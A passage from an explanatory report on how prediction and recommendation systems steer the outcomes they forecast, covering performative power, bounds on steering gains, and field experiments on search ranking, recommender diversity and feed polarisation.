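| Patients treated under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
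|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the better prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with the better prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with the worse prognosis | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with the worse prognosis | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

This works only if the mix of patients stays the same and nothing else affects their outcomes. The paper offers the table as a check on models already in use, not as a way to approve new ones. Its simulations show that harmful cases can occur without extreme treatment effects, and that the AUC can rise by more than 0.1 in these cases.

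A loss of calibration can also show that a model has changed outcomes. The paper proves that if a model is calibrated on the historical data and still calibrated once doctors use it, then its use either left treatment the same or changed it only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the original forecast of 40% survival for the fast group no longer matches the 20% who survive, which shows that the model has had an effect. Retraining removes this mismatch, so the hospital should compare the original forecasts with the new outcomes before retraining.

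American and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, a standard that would have favoured the radiotherapy model. The paper recommends a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors and compares the outcomes of all their patients with those of other doctors' patients. Randomising doctors rather than patients also makes it less likely that doctors will apply what they learn from the score to patients in the comparison group. In the radiotherapy example, 40% of patients whose doctors had the model would survive, compared with 50% of the rest, even though the retrained model's loss would be lower than the original's was before anyone used it.

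## Putting an upper limit on what steering can gain

Separating how much of a fall in loss came from learning and how much from steering requires a held-out group, or at least the old model's forecasts for new cases. Outside evaluators often have neither, but they can still ask how much steering could lower the loss at most, because a firm that can barely change what people do has little to gain from steering them.

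Hardt and colleagues call the relevant quantity *performative power*. Let z(u) be the data on person u as things stand, and z_f(u) the data on the same person if the firm switched to model f. Then

P = max over f of the average over u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

The evaluator chooses the people, the set of models and the measure of distance. For a yes-or-no outcome, P is the largest share of people whose outcome the firm could flip by changing its model. P is causal because it compares what people do with what the same people would do under another model. The evaluator doesn't need to know the firm's objective, its rivals or the boundaries of its market. Hardt and colleagues therefore propose using P in antitrust cases, where regulators often struggle to define a digital platform's market.

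### How power limits the gain

Ordinary supervised learning fits a model to data that some earlier model φ produced. Call the result θ_SL and the optimal model θ_PO. Hardt and colleagues prove that

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP,

where L is the most that a fixed model's loss can change per unit of distance in the data. The proof goes as follows:

- No model can move people's data by more than P on average from where they are now, so the data under any two models are at most 2P apart.
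- Moving from φ's data to another model's data therefore changes the loss of any fixed model by at most 2LP.
- On φ's data, θ_SL has the lowest loss of all the models, so it does at least as well there as θ_PO.
- Deployment can then raise the loss of θ_SL by at most 2LP and lower the loss of θ_PO by at most 2LP, which leaves θ_SL at most 4LP behind.

The bound is very loose for the 60% event with a feedback strength of 0.45. The firm moves the event furthest from its probability under the honest forecast by forecasting 0%, which lowers that probability from 60% to 33%. P is therefore 0.27, if nobody's answer changes in the opposite direction. Squared loss changes by at most 2 per unit when outcomes can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so L is 2 and the bound is 2.16. Steering actually gains only 0.02, and the honest forecast's total loss is only 0.24.

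An evaluator who knows more about the case can tighten the bound. If the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, L falls to 1. If the training data come from the model now in use, each 2P in the proof becomes P. If that model is also stable, deploying θ_SL changes nothing, so one of the two terms disappears.

| What the evaluator knows | Bound | Value at P = 0.27 | Power that guarantees a gain below 0.01 |
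|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes lie between 0 and 1 | 4LP, L = 2 | 2.16 | Under 1 person in 800 |
| Only 0 and 1 occur | 4LP, L = 1 | 1.08 | Under 1 in 400 |
| Also, the data come from the current model | 2LP, L = 1 | 0.54 | Under 1 in 200 |
| Also, the current model is stable | LP, L = 1 | 0.27 | Under 1 in 100 |

Even the last bound is larger than the entire loss. It is loose mostly because the third step of the proof ignores how badly an exaggerated forecast fits the old data. Here that poor fit adds 0.16 to the loss, which cancels most of the 0.18 reduction from moving the event.

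For yes-or-no events under squared loss, irreducible uncertainty gives a better limit. No forecast can have a loss below the uncertainty of the event it brings about. If the current forecast is correct at 60% and the firm can move the probability by at most P, the gain is at most

0.24 − (0.6 + P)(0.4 − P) = 0.2P + P²

At P = 0.27 the upper limit is 0.127, and the gain must be below 0.01 if P is under 0.041, or about one person in 24. This assumes that the firm's influence is spread evenly. If the firm could concentrate its influence on a few people and make their answers certain, it could gain 0.01 by flipping one answer in 60.

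The bound is most useful when power is very small, because then ordinary training is nearly as good as any steering strategy. It limits the forecasts themselves less tightly. Under squared loss, the two models' forecasts can still differ by 10 percentage points when steering is guaranteed to gain less than 0.01, because the limit on their distance shrinks only with the square root of P.

Large power doesn't show that steering would lower the loss. A forecast that shifts only the average of a number can have enormous power even though steering can't reduce its loss at all. For squared loss on a number without an upper limit, such as a price, L is infinite, so the bound doesn't limit the gain. Like α, P has to be measured over the whole period in which effects accumulate.

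### What raises and lowers power

Hardt and colleagues use a model to study what power depends on. In it, people change their features to get a favourable decision, as when video makers adjust their videos to get them promoted. The most effort people will put into this is the value of the decision to them minus the value of what they could get elsewhere.

Suppose promotion is worth 100 a month to a video maker, a rival platform would offer 70, and each minute of deviation from the maker's preferred length costs the maker 10. The maker will deviate by at most 3 minutes in either direction, so a change of model can move the length by at most 6 minutes. If the rival's offer rises to 90, that limit falls to 2 minutes. This kind of argument gives the upper limit on P needed to bound the gain.

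Personalization gives a firm more power to steer people. Suppose people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, nobody has adapted yet, and each person would raise their score by up to 10 points to pass. With a single pass mark, only the people within 10 points below it respond, by 5 points on average, so the average score rises by 0.5 points. If the firm can set a separate mark for each person, it can raise everyone's score by the full 10 points, 20 times as much.

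A firm that uses its power over people to improve its predictions can also leave them worse off. In a one-dimensional version of the model, ordinary training sets the pass mark where half of the applicants qualify, say at 50. The mark that minimises the loss after people respond is 60. An applicant who starts at 50 then has to spend as much as the decision is worth to get it, and so gains nothing. Hardt and colleagues nonetheless treat power as a potential for harm, not as harm itself. Fybish and Susnjak make a similar distinction in a matrix that rates a system's influence on its data separately from the consequences.

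Competition can leave a firm with no power to steer people. Hardt and colleagues consider two firms that offer identical services, with people free to choose the lower pass mark. At the symmetric equilibrium, both firms set the same mark. If one raises its mark, everyone moves to its rival, which still uses the old mark, so nobody's behaviour changes. If one lowers its mark, it accepts too many unqualified people and makes a loss. So if firms rule out loss-making models, neither has any power, however much people value the service. The result depends on people being able to switch freely, and Hardt and colleagues note that many people stick to one platform.

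With many firms, each firm's power can be small while their joint power is large. Suppose that each person follows one of several forecasters at random, and that every forecaster is scored on the whole population. With C forecasters, each has a fraction 1/C of a monopolist's power. For the 60% event with a total feedback strength of 0.45, the equilibrium forecasts are:

| Forecasters | Forecast | True probability | Loss |
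|---|---|---|---|
| One, or a cartel of any size | 100% | 78% | 0.220 |
| Two | 66.9% | 63.1% | 0.234 |
| Ten | 60.9% | 60.4% | 0.239 |
| Very many | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |

Hardt and colleagues prove in general that the equilibrium approaches a stable model as the number of firms grows, while firms that collude choose the optimal one. Firms can collude without an explicit agreement, since the same investors may own shares in all the competitors.

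The effect of competition depends heavily on the scoring rule. If each forecaster is scored only on its own followers, and they never switch, each one faces a monopolist's problem on a smaller scale and again forecasts 100%. Platforms usually measure their loss on their own users, so the number of competitors is a poor guide to how much a platform can gain by steering unless users can easily leave. Competition also doesn't remove influence. In the founding paper's coin example, a very large number of forecasters would settle on the stable forecast of 75%, which still makes the event 5 points likelier than a forecast of 50% would.

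### Measuring power on a screen

P is defined as the largest effect over all models, so measuring the effect of any one change gives a lower limit on P. Experiments can therefore show that a firm has power, but they can't rule that power out or give the upper limit that the bound requires.

The simplest change to study is the order of items on a page. Hardt and colleagues prove that power is at least as large as the effect on clicks of swapping the top two items, if what one person sees doesn't affect what others click. They apply this to a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who compared ads that narrowly won the top slot with ads that narrowly missed it. The top slot added 0.0048 clicks per display, which is 21% of the click rate in the second slot.

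In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured, without any help from the search engine, how many clicks move when ordinary search results are rearranged. They tested changes like those for which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017, when it found that Google had demoted rival shopping-comparison services and promoted its own. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

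Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged the results page in about 40 milliseconds, before it became visible. For each new search, the extension chose at random among the normal page and six altered ones. Three swapped two of the top three results, two hid advertising or shopping boxes, and one did both. Repeated searches got the same version so that participants wouldn't notice the changes. The 85 participants produced 45,625 usable clicks between September 2023 and January 2024, almost 99% of them on Google.

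Moving Google's first result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut the rate by 27 points, or 63%, and moving the second result to third place cut that result's clicks by 39%. On pages with a shopping box, which made up only 3.2% of the data, moving the top result down one place and putting ads and boxes above the results together cut its clicks by 66%.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the 66% figure to estimate how much traffic Google could divert from a rival shopping service. They assume that 80% of the service's referrals come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while it ranks in the top two, and that a demotion removes about 53% of the clicks. Multiplying these gives roughly 30%. Only the last factor comes from the experiment. The researchers personally recruited acquaintances as participants, so the exact figures may not hold for all users,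 although the Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place demotion in Britain. The Bing result, a loss of 53% for a one-place demotion, comes from about 600 searches.

A listing's position doesn't always affect what people choose. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024) reports that randomly shuffling the top listings reduced bookings by 8% when people searched from the search box, but made no difference when they searched on a map, where listings appear as pins. Higher-ranked pins still got more clicks, presumably because they marked more attractive listings. Anyone who used those clicks, without an experiment, to estimate the ranking's power to steer people would have wrongly concluded that it had some.

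The largest recent change to search pages is AI Overviews, summaries that Google generates and often places above the results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The data are observational, and searches that trigger an overview may differ from the rest.

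Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided that difficulty by running a randomized experiment. They followed 1,065 American participants for up to two weeks, using a browser extension that hid the overviews for one randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered an overview, people made 0.38 clicks per search on unpaid results when they saw it and 0.61 when they didn't, so the overviews cut clicks by 38%. In a later summary, they put the reduction at 39.8%. On searches that triggered no overview, the groups behaved alike. Participants without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

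A third group had all its searches redirected to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many participants dropped out, and many others tried to get around the extension. The dropouts make that group's results unreliable, but they also show that users may resist or leave when a change is too large. The European Commission similarly had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because the altered results were noticeably worse.

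### What clicks reveal about prediction loss

None of these experiments recorded a forecast, so none measured a gain in prediction loss, but their click rates allow a rough calculation. Suppose that each search leads to at most one click and that a forecaster can't tell one search from another. Overviews then lower the chance of a click from 61% to 38%, but they lower the irreducible uncertainty only from 0.238 to 0.236, because 61% and 38% are almost equally far from 50%.

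The same kind of change can matter much more when clicks are rare. If an overview caused the fall from 15% to 8%, it cut the uncertainty from 0.128 to 0.074. More clicks on the search ads mean more uncertainty, so a firm that cared only about its prediction loss would give every ad a worse position.

Swapping Google's top two results probably makes clicks harder to predict. The top result normally gets about 43% of clicks and the second about 15%. If their combined share stayed at 58% after the swap, the original second result would rise to 34% and the original top result would fall to 24%. Correct forecasts for the two would then have a total loss of 0.41 instead of 0.37.

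These averages can mislead if the forecaster can tell searches apart. An overview that fully answered some questions and left others open would make clicks easier for that forecaster to predict, even if the overall click rate stayed at 50%. To estimate the possible gain, an evaluator needs click rates with and without the change for each group of searches the forecaster can tell apart.

The search experiment also found that whichever result was listed first got the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the orders they tried were close to stable. A search engine that ranked results by observed clicks would therefore tend to keep whatever order it started with. Google's order did show signs of greater relevance, since its first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there. But that evidence came from trying other orders, and ordinary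 click records don't include those.

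## Judging whether recommenders make people's choices more alike

A recommender that puts the same items at the top of millions of screens could make people's choices more alike. It could also do the opposite, by leading each person to items that suit only them. An evaluator who wants to know which has happened needs to measure three things:

- *Variety per person* is how many different things one person chooses, and how evenly.
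- *Variety across everyone* is how evenly the whole population's choices are spread over the items. The usual measure is the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if all items sell equally well and close to 1 if a few items account for almost all sales.
- *Similarity between people* is how far two people's choices overlap. The *Jaccard index* divides the number of items that both people chose by the number that at least one of them chose.

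These can move in different directions, as an example with three users and four items shows:

| Situation | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Items per person | Items across everyone | Overlap between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate favourites | A | B | C | 1 | 3 | 0% |
| Shared hits | A, B | A, B | A, B | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| One hit | A | A | A | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Everyone tries everything | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 4 | 4 | 100% |

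Going from separate favourites to shared hits doubles each person's variety, reduces the variety across everyone and makes the users identical. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) use a similar example in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* to explain how a recommender can broaden each person's choices while narrowing the range chosen overall. Users are equally alike in the last two rows, although the variety across everyone is as low as possible in one row and as high as possible in the other.

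More similar people are not necessarily easier to predict. Suppose each user picks one of their items at random every evening. Under the many-outcome version of squared loss, a correct forecast has an expected loss of 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a forecaster who knows each user, the loss rises from 0 with separate favourites to 0.5 with shared hits. For a forecaster who can't tell the users apart, it falls from 0.67 to 0.5. In general,

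loss of one forecast for everyone = average loss of separate forecasts + differences between people,

where the last term is the average squared distance between each person's probabilities and the population's. If people become more alike while their individual variety stays the same, only the last term shrinks. Separate forecasts then lose some of their advantage but don't become any more accurate. For a recommender that knows its users well, the measure that bears on prediction loss is therefore the variety per person. Similarity helps mainly with new users, for whom the recommender has to rely on what others chose.

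### How simulations produce hits

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed how a recommender can create hits even if nobody's tastes change. In their simplest model, each customer buys one of two products, white or black, and without recommendations buys white with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and a customer accepts the recommendation with probability r. The chance that the next sale is white is p(1 − r) + r if white is ahead and p(1 − r) if black is ahead.

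With p = 70% and r = 50%, white's share settles at either 85% or 35%, depending on early sales. It reaches 85% about 73% of the time. Otherwise, the product that most customers would not have chosen on their own permanently keeps the larger share.

Recommendations also affect how predictable sales are. For a forecast of whether the next sale is white, the irreducible uncertainty is 0.21 without recommendations. With them, it is 0.1275 if white's share is 85% and 0.2275 if it is 35%, and the average is about 0.155, a quarter less than without them. The shop has made its customers easier to predict on average, but unintentionally, because it only recommends what has sold most.

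Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers and 50 products as points on a map. Customers prefer products close to them, but at first they know only the mainstream products near the centre and a few near themselves. The recommender uses *collaborative filtering*, which suggests what similar customers have bought. One version simply picks the most popular product among those customers, and another gives less weight to products that are popular with everyone. Over 1,000 runs, the average Gini coefficients were:

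| What customers see | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 |
| Collaborative filtering with less weight on popular products | 0.74 |
| Plain collaborative filtering | 0.81 |
| A list of the five best sellers | 0.85 |

The version with less weight on popular products also raised the average number of different products each customer bought, from 1.67 to 1.83, while the plain version lowered it to 1.47. Customers using the first version discovered new products, but often the same ones as each other.

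Several assumptions produce these results. The recommender learns only from sales, so it can't suggest a product that nobody has bought. A recommendation also makes a product more prominent, beyond making customers aware of it. When Fleder and Hosanagar removed the extra prominence, the plain version raised the Gini coefficient by only 1.4%, and the other version lowered it by 1.4%. A strong taste for variety among customers also reversed the other version's effect. They could get almost any result by changing the design. For example, recommending the worst-selling product cut the coefficient to 0.45.

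Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, looked at similarity between people. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, who each chose one new item at every step. People with similar tastes should make similar choices, so to judge how much similarity is too much, they used an ideal recommender that ranks items by their true value to each user. They compared each user's choices with those of the user the system identified as most similar.

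When the simulated recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then disappeared. When the recommenders retrained at every step on data that their own recommendations had influenced, the extra similarity kept growing, and the value of what users chose did not rise to match. This happened with every recommender except one that ranked items at random. Users who lost the most value had generally become the most similar to their nearest neighbour.

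Much of this depends on how strongly a list's order influences choices. The simulated users know on average 98% of an item's value to them, but they also weight each item by its position in the list. They choose the first item over a tenth item they value up to six times as much. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held for other weightings, but they didn't test letting users ignore the list, which would remove the effect.

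*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) compares several recommenders as users come to rely on them more, and finds that the effects differ between recommenders. Most of them made each person's choices more varied but reduced the variety across all users. The most accurate recommender, a neural network called NeuMF, increased individual variety the most, and when users relied on it fully, the variety across all users was about the same as without it. A recommender that is better at telling users apart is less likely to send them all to the same items.

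### Why two field experiments disagree

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a two-week experiment in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. About a tenth of users saw products also viewed by people who had viewed the current item, about another tenth saw products also bought by people who had bought it, and the rest saw no recommendations.

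Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales on fewer types of product, though the size of the effect varied. With recommendations based on purchases, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for home and pet products but didn't change for clothing. The share of sales going to the top subcategory rose from 2.2% to 5.6%. Niche products also sold more than before, but popular ones gained more.

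Lee and Hosanagar found no consistent change in the variety each person bought, but their experiment could hardly have detected one because most buyers bought a single item. Customers who got recommendations bought across more subcategories. In that group, 61 other subcategories had at least one customer who also bought from the top subcategory, compared with 43 in the group without recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that people explored more but in the same directions, as in the simulation.

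Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never listened to a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, all of them saw a row of ten podcasts to try. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each user's music history. The others saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who streamed any podcast, each person's streams were 11.5% less varied across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, and the differences between people were 6% larger. The Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so listening became less concentrated on hits. The last three changes are each roughly the reverse of what happens when people move from separate favourites to shared hits.

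Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict with the retail experiment to differences in algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. Differences in measures can't fully explain it, since both teams calculated Gini coefficients and got opposite results. A more likely reason is that the retailer's comparison group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw popular podcasts. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the same collaborative filter makes sales more concentrated than no recommendations do, but less concentrated than a best-seller list does, which matches the direction of both results.

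This remains an inference, because neither experiment included both comparison groups. The algorithms also differed. The retailer's was retrained on purchases every three days, so popular products could gain from their own popularity. This couldn't happen at Spotify, where the algorithm used music listening from before the experiment and its recommendations never changed. An evaluator should therefore ask what people would see without the recommender, and whether it is trained on behavior it has influenced.

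### Better recommenders at Netflix

Large platforms today usually have a recommender already, so their choice is whether to improve it. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, tested the effects of such an improvement in an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users. The better recommender increased total viewing and made users rely more on recommendations. It also shifted viewing from the biggest hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles, but barely changed viewing of the most obscure ones.

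This study is the strongest current evidence against the idea that better recommenders inevitably produce hits, but it comes from one company, whose employees carried it out. A shift toward moderately popular titles also doesn't show whether any two users' choices became more alike, since fans of the same genre could all move to the same moderately popular series.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate what would happen if Netflix used other recommenders. Recommending titles at random would cut engagement by 16% and hardly increase the variety of what people watch. Netflix's existing recommender produced much more variety than the non-random alternatives in the comparison. The researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly changed how often users saw different kinds of titles.

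The same study separates two reasons why people watch what Netflix recommends. Recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it. But matching titles to the users they suit explains seven times as much of the difference in viewing as this general effect. With a simpler algorithm, the two would matter almost equally, so Netflix's recommender relies heavily on learning people's tastes. Recommendations still change what people watch, because users would not have found some of the titles that suit them on their own.

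### Finding what people like or changing what they choose

People may watch a recommended film that they would have watched anyway. To test whether recommendations change what people watch, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, designed an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that predicts how users will rate films. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. In each group, they assigned one film to be available for recommendation, one to appear only in a survey and one to do neither.

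Over six months, the 1,006 users watched about 1.2% of the films that the site held back. Seeing a film in the survey raised the chance that a user watched it by 0.2 percentage points, and a recommendation raised that chance by 1.8 points, to 3.0%. About 40% of the viewings of recommended films would therefore have happened without the recommendation.

The recommender's hit rate, the share of recommended films that people watch, would be 2.5 times as high as the rate for equally promising films that it didn't recommend. None of that difference reflects better knowledge of the users. Squared loss would get worse, because even with correct forecasts, the irreducible uncertainty about whether a user watches a film is 0.012 at a 1.2% chance and 0.029 at a 3.0% chance. So recommendations can raise the hit rate while making it harder to predict whether a user will watch a film.

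The MovieLens users also gave their expected rating for films they hadn't seen. When they were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectation toward the site's prediction. This could reduce the prediction loss if their ratings after viewing also moved toward it. But the prediction may have been useful information about the film. To separate influence from information, the site would have to show randomly altered predictions, as the laboratory experiments on television viewers did.

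The other field experiments assigned users at random, so they establish that recommendations changed people's choices. They didn't measure prediction loss, though some of their results bear on it. Even the top subcategory made up only 5.6% of the retailer's sales, so giving every customer the same forecast of their next purchase's subcategory must produce a loss above 0.94, where the maximum is 1. The recommendations made sales measurably more concentrated, but purchases were still very hard to predict from overall popularity.

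Spotify's results come closer to measuring how predictable people's choices are. Holtz and colleagues measured the variety in each person's listening by its *entropy*, −Σ s ln s, where s is the share of listening in each category. This is also the expected logarithmic loss of a forecaster who knows those shares and predicts the category of the person's next stream. The 11.5% fall in average entropy therefore suggests that personalisation made it easier to predict which category listeners would choose.

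Personalisation could have lowered average entropy just by changing who listened. It brought in 36% more listeners, and someone who streams one podcast with a single category tag has an entropy of zero. Holtz and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating the effect on people who would have listened in either group. Those people's entropy fell by an estimated 0.070, almost the same as the raw difference of 0.071. But this estimate assumes that age, gender and length of membership capture the relevant differences between them and people who listened only because of personalisation.

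Fewer than a tenth of users in either group streamed a podcast, so when personalisation raised that share, it moved closer to 50% and made it harder to predict who would listen. When Holtz and colleagues included everyone, counting non-listeners as having no variety, average entropy was 21% higher with personalisation. Uncertainty therefore fell if the forecaster has to predict only what listeners choose, but rose if the forecaster also has to predict whether people listen.

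An experiment that measured the change in prediction loss directly would combine features of these designs:

1. Assign people at random to see no recommendations, a list of popular items or personalised recommendations.
2. Before anyone sees anything, store the system's forecast for each person and each item on a fixed list, including items that the system would not recommend.
3. Score the stored forecasts in all three groups, with the people who see no recommendations as the held-out group.
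4. Fit a new forecasting model in each group with the same information about users and the same amount of data. If the lowest achievable loss differs, the recommendations changed how predictable people are.
5. Stop the recommendations and keep measuring.

Suppose the system forecasts that a person will choose comedy over drama on 80% of evenings. If the person does so with or without recommendations, the loss is 0.16 either way, and the system has found an existing taste. If the person would choose comedy on only 60% of evenings without recommendations but on 80% with them, the loss is 0.28 without them and 0.16 with them, and the difference of 0.12 is due to steering.

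The last step shows whether recommendations changed people's preferences or only the options in front of them. At Spotify, the differences between the groups shrank quickly after the experiment and in some cases disappeared. This suggests two weeks of personalised recommendations had little lasting effect on tastes. Longer exposure could have a larger effect, as models of changing preferences predict. Spotify's later data can't show whether it does, because the company gave everyone the personalised row about a month after the experiment.

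## Judging whether recommenders polarize their users

People's choices can become less alike without polarizing, as happened with Spotify's podcast listeners. Most of the field evidence on polarization concerns politics, where researchers use the word for three different things:

- *Polarized exposure* means that people on each side see mostly content from their own side.
- *Polarized beliefs* means that people's opinions on issues move toward opposite extremes.
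- *Affective polarization* means that people like their own party more and the other party less. Researchers often ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100 and take the difference.

A feed can show people more polarized content without changing their beliefs, and people who agree on most policies can still come to dislike each other.

### Which kind would make clicks easier to predict

Polarized exposure changes which posts a recommender makes predictions about. Polarized beliefs and feelings change how people respond to a given post, and they lower prediction loss only if they make each person's responses more consistent.

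Suppose a moderate user likes 4% of left-wing posts and 4% of right-wing posts. With correct forecasts, the expected squared loss is 0.0384 per post. The user then turns partisan and likes 7% of one side's posts and 1% of the other's. In an evenly mixed feed, the average loss falls by only 2%, to 0.0375. If the feed then shows only the favoured side, the user likes more posts, but the loss rises to 0.0651, 70% higher than at the start, because likes are harder to predict when their probability is closer to 50%.

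Hostility toward the other party can also make a user harder to predict, for example by raising their chance of liking an angry post from 4% to 7%. Polarization lowers the loss a lot only when responses start near 50%, as in the earlier example of the user who clicked on half of all political articles before turning partisan.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran the best-known experiments from September 24 to December 23, 2020, around the US presidential election. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen users of both platforms a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). They had predicted this would reduce the polarization of both beliefs and feelings, according to Tech Policy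 Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. These users saw different content and used the platforms less, but neither kind of polarization changed significantly.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) began by measuring what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. But only about a fifth of users got more than 75% of their content from like-minded sources, and political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

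They then ran an experiment with 23,377 users. For half of them, Facebook moved all content from like-minded sources down the feed, which cut its share from 53.7% to 36.2%. Politically neutral sources filled most of the gap, while the share from opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%.

None of the eight preregistered measures of attitudes changed significantly. These included affective polarization, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

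### The dispute over emergency measures

Facebook's algorithm changed while these experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with this altered algorithm but did not report the changes in their paper. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

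Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused a 24% drop throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's feed would have contained about 22% less than the chronological one. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The drop also covered only a little over half of the experiment, and a surge of false claims about the election could have masked part of the changes' effect.

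This affects the conclusion about attitudes too, because the comparison group may have seen a less polarizing feed than usual. The experiment therefore doesn't show what Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have done. Guess and colleagues had noted that a different ranking system might give different results. In the experiment on like-minded sources, both groups kept an algorithmic feed, so the changes presumably reached both. That comparison is still valid, but only for the feed as it was in those months.

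The dispute later widened to Meta's role in the research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two members of the 2020 team, denied that the academics had given Meta control over how to code the variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objected that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

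The paper by Nyhan and colleagues supports part of each position. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block publication and did not pay them. But an internal Facebook classifier produced the scores for users' political leanings, and academic control over the analysis doesn't show how the ordinary feed would have compared.

### Switching the algorithm on

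The 2020 experiments took things away from people, many of whom had used Facebook for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's cooperation. X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and 24% of the participants had been using the chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

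Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes. Switching it on moved people's views on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

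The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched it on started to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, so turning the algorithm off leaves much of its influence in place. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

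Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from other users in ways that make them respond differently. Reweighting the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but it could not account for unmeasured traits such as personality. The result for switching on also comes from only about 1,200 people.

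A shift of 0.12 standard deviations in one direction is not polarization, and it probably didn't make people easier to predict. For a forecaster who can't tell users apart, uncertainty about whether someone thinks the Trump investigations are unacceptable rose from 0.158 to 0.189, because the share of users who think so moved closer to 50%. Uncertainty about whether someone views Ukraine's president negatively rose from 0.222 to 0.242. The pattern might differ for a forecaster who knew each user's party, since the change seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

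### Hostile posts

The algorithms in these experiments changed many things about a feed at once. Other researchers have looked specifically at posts that attack political opponents.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's algorithm, which ranked posts by predicted engagement, with a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. Ranking by what users said they wanted would have reduced angry and hostile posts, but might also have shown people more content they already agreed with.

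*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that tested whether posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes make people more hostile. A browser extension used a language model to find these posts on X. For a week, it moved them up the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and down for others. Seeing more of them made people feel colder toward the other party, and seeing fewer made them feel warmer. The effect was about two points, which is comparable to three years of change in those feelings in the United States, according to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works. Nobody tested how long the effect lasted.

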